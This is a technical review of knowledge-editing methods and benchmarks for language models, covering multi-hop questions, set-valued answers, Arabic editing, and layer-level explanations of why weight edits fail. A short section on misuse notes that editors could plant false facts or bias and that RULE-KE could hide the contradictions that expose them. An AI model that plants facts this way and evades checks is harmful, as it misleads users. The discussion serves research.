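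*ChainEdit* also tests whether the model fails because it doesn't know the other facts it needs. When the researchers kept only questions whose intermediate facts the model knew, MEMIT-Merge alone still scored 19.5%, against 71.0% with the implied edits. Without those edits, putting the intermediate fact in the prompt raised the score only to 33.1%. The models evidently had trouble combining an edited fact with what they already knew, as Cheng and colleagues had supposed.

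Having the model check the rules added only 0.3 to 7 points to Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on implied facts, depending on the editor. Some edits have no single correct consequence. If an edit makes Alice and Carol siblings, either Alice gets Carol's father or Carol gets Alice's. *ChainEdit* can represent both possibilities, but leaves the choice to the user or another system.

*Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, from Paderborn University in June 2026, uses AMIE-3 to create tests instead of edits. It mines rules from DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia, and has a language model turn them into questions. Its main result is a gap of up to 24 points between scores on edited facts and scores on the facts they imply. That gap comes from fine-tuning GPT-2-large, which scored 24.58 on edited facts and 0.45 on implied ones. The scores are F1, which gives partial credit when only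 some of the words match.

This adds little evidence against current editors. The researchers tested only GPT-2 models, and with every editor the models gave exactly correct answers to fewer than 8% of the questions about the edited facts, so most edits seem not to have worked. One editor, Knowledge Neurons, scored higher on implied facts than on edited ones (14.26 against 1.34 on one dataset), which is hard to explain if the test measures what it should.

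The mined rules are also a problem. In one printed example, a shared thumbnail image is taken to mean that one item is the "primary topic" of another. In the paper's main example, changing the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian is supposed to change her husband's too, because spouses typically share citizenship. But a correlation in a database doesn't mean that editing one fact should change the other, and RULE-KE's support value doesn't distinguish correlations from rules that justify such a change.

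### Editing in Arabic

*MQA-KEAL*, the paper on Arabic, dates from September 2024, with Muhammad Asif Ali as first author and Wang as last. Like RULE-KE, its editor uses rules, but it applies them while answering a question, to choose among the edits it has retrieved. RULE-KE uses its rules to write new edits before anyone asks a question.

The paper illustrates the problem with a question about the hometown of the author of *Reading Lolita in Tehran*. A search for similar text returns the irrelevant fact that Lolita's hometown is Tehran. The system therefore stores edits as triples and splits the question into a starting entity and a list of relations. For each step, it retrieves the ten most similar edits and goes through them in order. It accepts an edit if the subject matches and the relation in the question implies the one in the edit, as "father of" implies "parent of". Otherwise, it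 accepts an edit that follows from the steps so far, as living in a city implies living on that city's continent. If no rule fits, it takes the most similar edit above a threshold, or asks the language model if there is none.

The paper introduces two datasets. MQUAKE-AR is an Arabic translation of MQuAKE, made with automated tools and checked in part by native speakers. MQA-AEVAL has 229 new cases, mostly about recent events on the Arabian Peninsula, and all but 20 need only two steps. Using GPT-3.5 with all cases edited, the system scored 41.65% on MQA-AEVAL, compared with 32.64% for MeLLo.

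In an ablation on the translated MQuAKE-T with all edits applied, MeLLo scored 45.41%, the new system without its rules scored 55.01%, and the full system scored 65.45%. The rules therefore account for about half of the system's lead over MeLLo. The paper doesn't compare the system with TEMPLE-MQA, which has a similar design, so it's unclear whether Arabic needed a new method or just translated prompts.

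The system cannot undo an early mistake, and this matters more with each extra step. If each step is right 80% of the time, independently, a three-step answer is right only about half the time. In a sample of 50 errors, the researchers attributed 25% to retrieval, 17% to bad splitting, about 11% to the model's own knowledge, and the rest, nearly half, to "miscellaneous" causes. Most methods that address ripple effects have the same vulnerability because they reason in a chain, according to *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, by Guo, Sun and colleagues. *EchoEdit*, by Shi, Huang and colleagues, also reports that existing editors generally struggle with ripple effects in multi-hop questions.

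### Questions with sets of answers

Every fact so far has had one object, but a film has many actors and a company may have several founders. COMPKE, which Cheng and colleagues released in June 2025, contains 11,924 questions about facts with multiple objects. An edit replaces one set of objects with another, written (s, r, O → O′), so it can add or delete objects as well as swap them. To answer a question, a model may need to look up a relation for every member of a set, keep the members that meet a condition, or take the intersection or union of two sets. One question is about the nationality of the person who is both a sibling of Mona Simpson and a founder of Apple.

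The paper's main example concerns the films *Christine* and *Pacific Heights*. The edit changes where *Christine* was filmed:

{Los Angeles} → {San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York}

*Pacific Heights* was filmed in San Francisco and Los Angeles. The question is where both films were shot, so the model must intersect their sets of locations. Before the edit, the answer is Los Angeles alone. Afterwards, it is San Francisco and Los Angeles. New York is excluded because only one of the films was shot there.

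COMPKE's two main scores are the share of new answers that the model gives (here, San Francisco) and the share of retained answers that it still gives (here, Los Angeles). Overall accuracy is the average of the two.

Neither score penalizes wrong answers. A model that adds New York still gets full marks, as does one that keeps giving an answer the edit should have removed. COMPKE therefore includes deletions but doesn't measure whether they worked. One of the three phrasings of the example question, "Where were the movies Christine and Pacific Heights filmed?", could also be read as asking for every location of either film. A model that lists all three cities loses no marks, so this ambiguity doesn't show up in the scores.

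### How the editors failed

Cheng and colleagues tested two weight editors and two memory-based ones. These are some of their results, in percent:

| Model | Editor | New answers, one edit | Retained answers, one edit | New answers, 3,000 edits | Retained answers, 3,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | MEMIT | 20.99 | 23.86 | 1.52 | 3.75 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MeLLo | 5.40 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 2.00 |
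| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | 29.40 | 27.72 | 1.88 | 2.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MeLLo | 17.78 | 13.38 | 8.98 | 12.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MEMIT | 4.90 | 33.22 | 5.03 | 29.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MeLLo | 14.06 | 17.95 | 8.98 | 14.17 |
| GPT-3.5 | MeLLo | 49.21 | 44.88 | 32.61 | 38.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | PokeMQA | 23.20 | 25.15 | 20.20 | 22.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | MeLLo | 22.07 | 25.19 | 18.75 | 22.14 |
| GPT-4o-mini | PokeMQA | 36.60 | 42.33 | 28.36 | 35.02 |

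MEMIT's lead on Qwen2.5-3B is surprising, since memory-based editors usually do better on multi-hop questions. Cheng and colleagues attribute it mainly to overfitting, meaning that the edited model repeats the new fact whenever the question is related to it. In their example, the question is which institutions both Ted Schroeder and Laurene Powell Jobs attended. After an edit changes Schroeder's institutions to the Wharton School and the University of Cambridge, the correct answer is Wharton alone. The model names both of Schroeder's institutions and still gets full marks for new answers. The paper does not say how often this happened.

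MeLLo's low scores on Qwen2.5-3B have a different cause. According to Cheng and colleagues, small models often can't follow the long instructions that memory-based editors rely on. Missing knowledge may also contribute, because the researchers removed facts that GPT-3.5 couldn't recall but did not check whether the smaller models knew the remaining ones.

On Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT's overall accuracy falls only slightly, from 19.06% with one edit to 17.12% with 3,000, and is higher than MeLLo's in both settings. Nearly all of that accuracy comes from retained answers, which were already correct before the edit, and MEMIT gives only about 5% of the new answers. An editor that did nothing would produce much the same pattern. The paper reports no scores for unedited models, which would have shown whether MEMIT was effectively doing nothing.

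MEMIT collapses on the Qwen models when edits are made in large batches. After one edit, Qwen2.5-3B answers a question about shared award nominations in a normal sentence. After 100 edits, it produces broken English mixed with fragments of code, and after 1,000, it produces mostly a few repeated Chinese characters. Qwen2.5-7B does better at first, but its overall accuracy falls from 24.46% after 100 edits to 1.97% after 3,000.

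MeLLo sometimes leaves out the logical step. One question is which country the person who directed both *Thief* and *Ali* belongs to. MeLLo generates the subquestion "Who directed *Thief*?", gets "Michael Mann", retrieves an edit that makes Mann Italian, and records "Italy" as the answer to that subquestion. It does the same for *Ali* and answers "Italy". The answer is right only because both films have the same director, which MeLLo never checked.

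Cheng and colleagues explain that the examples in MeLLo's original prompt contain no intersections. They supplied examples with intersections for the main experiments, so this failure doesn't account for the scores in the table. But it shows that a step-by-step editor may depend on someone anticipating the form of the question.

The abstract lists MeLLo's accuracy on GPT-4o-mini as 39.47%, but in the table that figure is PokeMQA's and MeLLo's is 23.63%. The version that Cheng and colleagues published in the ACL proceedings has the same discrepancy. The two rows of the table may have been swapped, since MeLLo scores higher than PokeMQA on each of the other four models. Until someone corrects the abstract or the table, these scores can't show which editor works better on GPT-4o-mini.

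Cheng and colleagues also found that MeLLo and PokeMQA score lower on COMPKE than on MQuAKE with this model, and concluded that COMPKE is harder. That is probably true, but the scores aren't directly comparable because MQuAKE's scoring rule is generous.

COMPKE may also contain conflicting edits, as MQuAKE does. The researchers removed cases that edit the same fact in different ways, but as they describe it, this filter would miss a conflict like the one over Nigeria in MQuAKE, where the clashing edits changed different facts. The paper leaves out TEMPLE-MQA and RULE-KE, so it doesn't show how the group's own memory-based methods handle sets. TEMPLE-MQA plans a single path, which cannot include an intersection.

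### The warning about misuse

The ethics statement in the COMPKE paper warns that people could abuse knowledge editing to add misinformation, malicious content or bias to a model. It says the work "must not be used under critical settings", but proposes no way to prevent or detect such abuse.

The risk comes from the technique itself. The invented edits in these benchmarks are false statements, so a high score on them means an editor is good at making a model assert falsehoods. RULE-KE could make the problem worse, because one way to notice a planted fact is to check whether the model's answers about related facts contradict it, and RULE-KE is designed to remove those contradictions.

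## Why facts edited into the weights fail in longer questions (October 2024 onward)

Suppose someone edits the weights of GPT-J to change the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The model then answers "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Spain, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) examined the model's internals to find out why in the IFMET paper, *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*.

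### Reading the model layer by layer

The question about Picasso has two steps, from Picasso to Spain and from Spain to its capital. It never names Spain, so Spain is an implicit subject that the model has to work out. Zhang, Li and colleagues wanted to know where the model does this.

They used LogitLens, a way of reading a model's intermediate states as words. Normally, only the state after the last layer becomes a prediction. LogitLens applies the same conversion to the hidden state hₗ after an earlier layer l:

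pₗ = softmax(W_U hₗ)

W_U is the matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers computed these probabilities at the last token of the question, where the model produces its answer. The probability of the implicit subject peaked at layers 15 to 17 of GPT-J's 28, and that of the answer at layers 21 to 24. The subject showed no such peak in direct questions. The researchers rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, so the peaks show the layers where a word's probability is highest but not how high it is.

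This order doesn't prove that the model uses the subject to find the answer. To test this, they changed the hidden state at one layer so that the subject's score became the lowest in the vocabulary, while changing the other scores as little as possible, and then let the model finish. The probability of the correct answer fell when they did this at layers 17 to 19. Suppressing an unrelated token had no clear effect.

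A similar experiment on the MLP layers pointed to layers 17 to 21, but the published description is unclear. According to the formulas, the researchers changed an MLP layer's output and then measured the answer's probability in that same output, with no computation in between for the change to affect. One figure caption refers to the layer's input instead, which would make more sense.

They concluded that the model answers a direct question by retrieving the fact from shallow MLP layers, at the token that names the subject. When the same fact is a later step in a longer question, the model retrieves it from deeper MLP layers, at the last token. Existing editors change only the shallow layers, so the model still retrieves Madrid from the deeper ones.

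This predicts that an edit will work in the first step of a question and fail in the second. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this with PMET, which edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, on about 300 two-hop questions with the edited fact in the first step and about 300 with it in the second. The edited model answered 64.29% of the first set correctly and 2.93% of the second. The different facts in the two sets can't explain much of the gap, because the unedited model gave the original answers to 50.62% of the first set and 41.72% of the second.

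### How IFMET edits twice

IFMET stands for "Interpretability-Guided Furtherance Model Editing in a Transformer". It runs PMET twice, with different prompts and layers:

1. A direct prompt, "The capital city of Spain is", edits layers 3 to 8 at the last token of the subject's name.
2. A two-hop prompt, such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is", edits layers 16 to 20 at the last token of the prompt.

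For the second prompt, the system needs a fact that leads to Spain. It searches Wikidata for triples with Spain as their object and keeps those the model can recall.

Each stage first uses gradient descent to find an adjustment δ to an MLP layer's current output v, so that the target output v* = v + δ makes the model produce the new object. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes a neutral prompt such as "Spain is a". PMET adjusts the outputs of both the attention and the MLP parts during this search, but uses only the MLP result to change the weights.

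The stage then calculates new weights Ŵ that minimize

λ‖ŴK₀ − WK₀‖² + ‖ŴK_E − V_E‖²

W is the layer's current weight matrix. The columns of K₀ are the input patterns (keys) for facts to preserve, and the columns of K_E are the keys for the edits. The columns of V_E are the target outputs v*. The first term penalizes changes to preserved facts, the second penalizes edits that miss their target, and the number λ sets the balance. The solution is Ŵ = W + Δ, where

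Δ = (V_E − WK_E) K_Eᵀ (C₀ + K_E K_Eᵀ)⁻¹

This is MEMIT's formula in different notation, with C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ. The objective gives λC₀ where the printed solution has C₀, so the researchers presumably absorbed λ into C₀. They set λ to 6,000 in their experiments on GPT-J.

### What the second edit adds

On the 3,000 cases of MQuAKE-CF-3K, IFMET raised GPT-J's average multi-hop accuracy from 17.04% with PMET to 31.01%. These are the results, in percent, with one case edited at a time and a prompt that asks the model to write out its reasoning:

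| Position of the edits | Cases | New answer, PMET | New answer, IFMET | Old answer, PMET | Old answer, IFMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1,824 | 19.84 | 31.69 | 23.12 | 17.71 |
| Middle | 390 | 14.32 | 19.49 | 30.43 | 28.20 |
| Late | 786 | 11.91 | 35.15 | 43.22 | 26.27 |
| All | 3,000 | 17.04 | 31.01 | 29.35 | 21.32 |

The gain is largest for late edits, as expected from the explanation. The gain for early edits is also consistent with it, because that group includes cases where the edits continue into later steps. With IFMET, the model still gives the old answer to about a quarter of the questions with late edits.

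The researchers then removed or changed one part of the second stage at a time, or left out the first stage. In the table below, "edited facts" is the share of edits for which the model assigns a higher probability to the new object than to the old one. "Specificity" is the share of neighbouring facts that the edit leaves unchanged.

| Version, on GPT-J | Multi-hop accuracy | Edited facts | Specificity |
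|---|---|---|---|
| PMET | 15.94 | 88.21 | 78.60 |
| Full IFMET | 28.38 | 99.56 | 69.87 |
| Without the first stage | 23.14 | 66.59 | 62.61 |
| Direct prompt in the second stage | 17.69 | 100.00 | 77.71 |
| Second stage not at the last token | 18.12 | 88.21 | 78.60 |
| Second stage in shallow layers | 15.07 | 99.56 | 70.31 |

The two-hop prompt has little effect in shallow layers and the direct prompt has little effect in deep layers, which is good evidence for combining them. All the multi-hop scores correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 458, so the subset probably has 458 cases, and a difference of one or two points would be only about five to nine cases.

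Zhang, Li and colleagues call the loss of specificity slight, but the edit disturbs about nine more of every 100 neighbouring facts. The two-hop prompt seems to cause this loss, since specificity falls almost as far when that prompt is used to edit shallow layers, and hardly at all when a direct prompt is used to edit deep ones.

The results on LLaMA-2-7B were similar. Multi-hop accuracy rose from 16.38% to 28.38%, and specificity fell from 73.41% to 65.50%. The paper's text gives IFMET's editing time on GPT-J as about 2.5 times PMET's, but its table lists 9.7 seconds for IFMET and 5.0 for PMET, a little under twice as long.

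### Practising on the test

IFMET's two-hop prompts use only relations that occur in MQuAKE, the benchmark used to test the result, so the second stage edits the model with the same kinds of question that appear in the test. The published procedure also has no step to keep a test question's starting fact out of the editing prompts. For example, if a test question is about Picasso's country, an editing prompt could also use Picasso.

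An editor may also score well on MQuAKE just by making the model repeat the new object. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) counted 1,852 cases in MQuAKE-CF-3K where an edit's new object is the final answer. In the Spain example, a model that says "Hartford" whenever a question asks for a capital would be marked correct.

Another experiment partly addresses the first concern. Zhang, Li and colleagues had LLaMA-2 write the two-hop prompts from its own knowledge, without Wikidata. With one case edited at a time, multi-hop accuracy was 26.86%, close to the 28.38% for the Wikidata prompts. With 100 cases, it was 22.49%, compared with 27.29% for the Wikidata prompts and 15.50% for PMET. So IFMET doesn't depend on a database. But the examples LLaMA-2 had to imitate used familiar MQuAKE relations, such as citizenship, authorship and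 place of education. A test with relations that the editing prompts never used would be more convincing.

### Do other models and editors show the same pattern?

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), which Zhang, Li and colleagues cite, independently supports the idea that models answer such questions in order. Biran's team asked unedited LLaMA and Pythia models questions such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" They copied hidden states into a separate prompt that makes the model describe what each state represents. John Lennon appeared in the early layers, at the end of the phrase "the performer of 'Imagine'". The information then moved to the last token, where Yoko Ono appeared in later layers. So the peak at layers 15 to 17 in GPT-J probably shows the implicit subject arriving at the last token after the model has identified it elsewhere.

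Biran and colleagues also copied states from later layers back into earlier ones and let the model continue. For 32% to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one copy produced the right answer. This is an upper limit, because they tried many pairs of layers and counted any success. The result suggests that later layers sometimes lack a fact that earlier layers have. Some failures on multi-hop questions are therefore not caused by editing.

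The position of the edited fact matters for other editors too. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, compared ROME, which edits an early layer, with WISE, which adds new weights in a late one. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* moved ROME's edit between layers of GPT-J. These are their accuracies on two-hop questions, in percent:

| Editor and model | Layer edited | Edited fact first | Edited fact second |
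|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-J | 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 |
| ROME, GPT-J | 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| ROME, Llama-3-8B | 5 | 16.66 | 7.81 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 10.57 | 8.33 |
| WISE, Llama-3-8B | late | 49.85 | 67.36 |
| WISE, Qwen2.5-7B | late | 8.33 | 33.59 |

In every row, early edits work better for the first step and late edits work better for the second. This strongly supports the general explanation, although the gap is much smaller for ROME on newer models than for PMET on GPT-J.

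However, deeper edits in the GPT-J comparison worked less well when the question about the edited first fact was reworded. Accuracy was 92.5% for an edit at layer 5 and 31.7% at layer 20. ROME's edit responds to a particular input pattern for the subject. The patterns for the original and reworded prompts had a cosine similarity of about 0.80 at layer 5, but only about 0.50 at layer 25.

They also tried writing the same direct edit into six layers at once. Average accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 16.1% to 31.6%, and accuracy when the edited fact came second rose from 3.9% to 39.8%. However, specificity on a separate test fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, so the model may often have been repeating the new object, which is the right answer whenever the edited fact comes second. When the edited fact came first, the new object was only the intermediate answer, and the model gave it in 55.8% of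 the cases it would otherwise have answered correctly, compared with 3.2% before editing. The accuracy gains therefore may not contradict IFMET's finding that deep layers need two-hop prompts.

### Leftover knowledge and weak signals

One of IFMET's own results fits the explanation poorly. A model that writes out its reasoning should reach the words "the capital of Spain", which leaves a direct question that the edited shallow layers can answer. Yet for late edits, written reasoning raised PMET's accuracy only from 6.52% to 11.91%, and the model gave the old answer 43.22% of the time. Perhaps GPT-J skipped steps, the longer text weakened the edit, or the old fact remains even where the editor has written the new one.

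Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing*, argue for this last possibility. They measured how strongly an edited model still favours the old object:

Retain Score = (Dₒ − μ) / σ

Dₒ is the old object's score as the next token, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all tokens' scores. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the model gave the old answer more often and the correct answer less often in cases with higher Retain Scores.

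Their editor, KELE, adds a penalty of max(0, Dₒ − D_k) to ROME's search for the new output, where Dₒ is the old object's score and D_k is the k-th highest score. The penalty lowers the old object's score until it no longer exceeds D_k. Average accuracy on MQuAKE rose from 14.56% with ROME to 24.04% with KELE, and from 27.46% to 43.18% when the model wrote out its reasoning. The version that Zhang, Fang and colleagues published as *KELE* (2025) also reports substantial gains on LLaMA-2.

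KELE uses only direct prompts and edits only layer 12 of GPT-J, so an editor can make progress without IFMET's second stage. ROME normally edits layer 5, so some of KELE's gain could come from the change of layer. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, since ROME did slightly worse at layer 10 than at layer 5 in the later GPT-J comparison. It's not clear whether KELE or IFMET works better. ROME with written reasoning scores 27.46% in one paper and 18.1% in the other, so the two papers' tests must differ.

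The two explanations are compatible, because old knowledge in the deep layers is one kind of leftover knowledge. KELE's results suggest that there are others.

Yao and colleagues propose, as a third cause, that the implicit subject may not reach the last token clearly enough. In Llama-3-8B, they could detect it there in 67.8% of the questions the model answered correctly, but in only 17.7% of those where the model knew both facts and never managed to combine them. Rewriting a fact in the deep layers won't help if the signal needed to retrieve it doesn't reach the last token. *ACE* (2025) describes the same process in more detail in GPT-J and Qwen3-8B, where "query" neurons for an implicit subject activate "value" neurons that carry the next piece of information.

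Yao and colleagues' editor, CaKE, fine-tunes small added matrices in every layer on exercises that require the new fact. If the edit makes somebody a citizen of Japan, for example, the model may be told that a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and have to answer which page mentions that person's country. These exercises don't resemble MQuAKE's questions, so CaKE is less open to the objection about practising on the test.

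Yao and colleagues also wrote their own version of IFMET, because its code was not public. These are their multi-hop accuracies on MQuAKE-CF-3K, in percent:

| Editor | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 11.5 | 11.1 |
| ROME | 17.6 | 10.7 |
| IFMET | 23.2 | 25.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the new facts (LoRA) | 27.6 | 24.9 |
| CaKE | 57.3 | 61.4 |

An outside group has therefore reproduced IFMET's advantage over editors that change only shallow layers. But ordinary fine-tuning with small added matrices does about as well as IFMET, and CaKE does more than twice as well. IFMET's original code might have scored higher.

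### Whether to edit weights at all

Zhang, Li and colleagues compare IFMET only with other methods that edit weights. They acknowledge that some methods do well on multi-hop questions without changing the weights, but give several reasons for editing the weights anyway.

Their scientific reason for editing weights is that it helps explain how models use internal knowledge differently from text in a prompt. This is convincing, and the experiments on hidden states are arguably the paper's most useful part. They also believe that editing weights changes knowledge more fundamentally and precisely, but the loss of specificity counts against the claim of precision.

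Their practical reasons are that retrieval makes the model process extra text for every question, that finding the right fact becomes harder as the memory grows, and that attackers can exploit a system that relies on outside text to steal data or manipulate the model. TEMPLE-MQA's retrieval accuracy falls with more edits, which supports the second reason. The security risk is real, but someone with access to the weights can plant false facts there too, where they are harder to inspect than entries in a memory.

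*Knowledge Updating?* (2025) argues instead for having the model reason over supplied text. It concludes from earlier studies that direct editing is not an effective or reliable way to fix outdated knowledge, partly because small changes to the weights can damage other abilities. The damage varies by editing method, though. Yao and colleagues found that MEMIT left Llama-3-8B's scores on four general benchmarks almost unchanged, while ROME cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a common-sense test from 82.31% to 72.57%.

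More basically, an edited model may not have learned the new fact at all. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine editors, including PMET, after 2,000 edits. One edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but it tends to do the same after "is not". On facts from MQuAKE, Llama-3-8B edited with PMET gave the new answer 91.3% of the time after the normal prompt and 64.9% after the negated one. Even when the edit itself said "is not", the model gave the rejected answer to the normal prompt 81.5% of the time.

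Liu and colleagues suspect that editors create a shortcut from the subject to the new object that largely bypasses the words in between. In their table, PMET produced the new object after only 7.2% of the negated prompts on the Wiki-Counterfact dataset, compared with 73.8% of the normal ones. This contradicts their claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. The main results also include no unedited model, so they don't show how much of the trouble with "not" existed before the edits.

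In a second test, Liu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B whether statements of the edited facts were true or false. After PMET edited in facts from MQuAKE, the model answered 11.9% of these questions correctly, although it completed 68.2% of the same statements correctly. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model was mostly rejecting the facts it had been edited to state. Liu and colleagues did not test IFMET, but it uses PMET in both stages, and neither stage includes an example in which the new object is the wrong answer.
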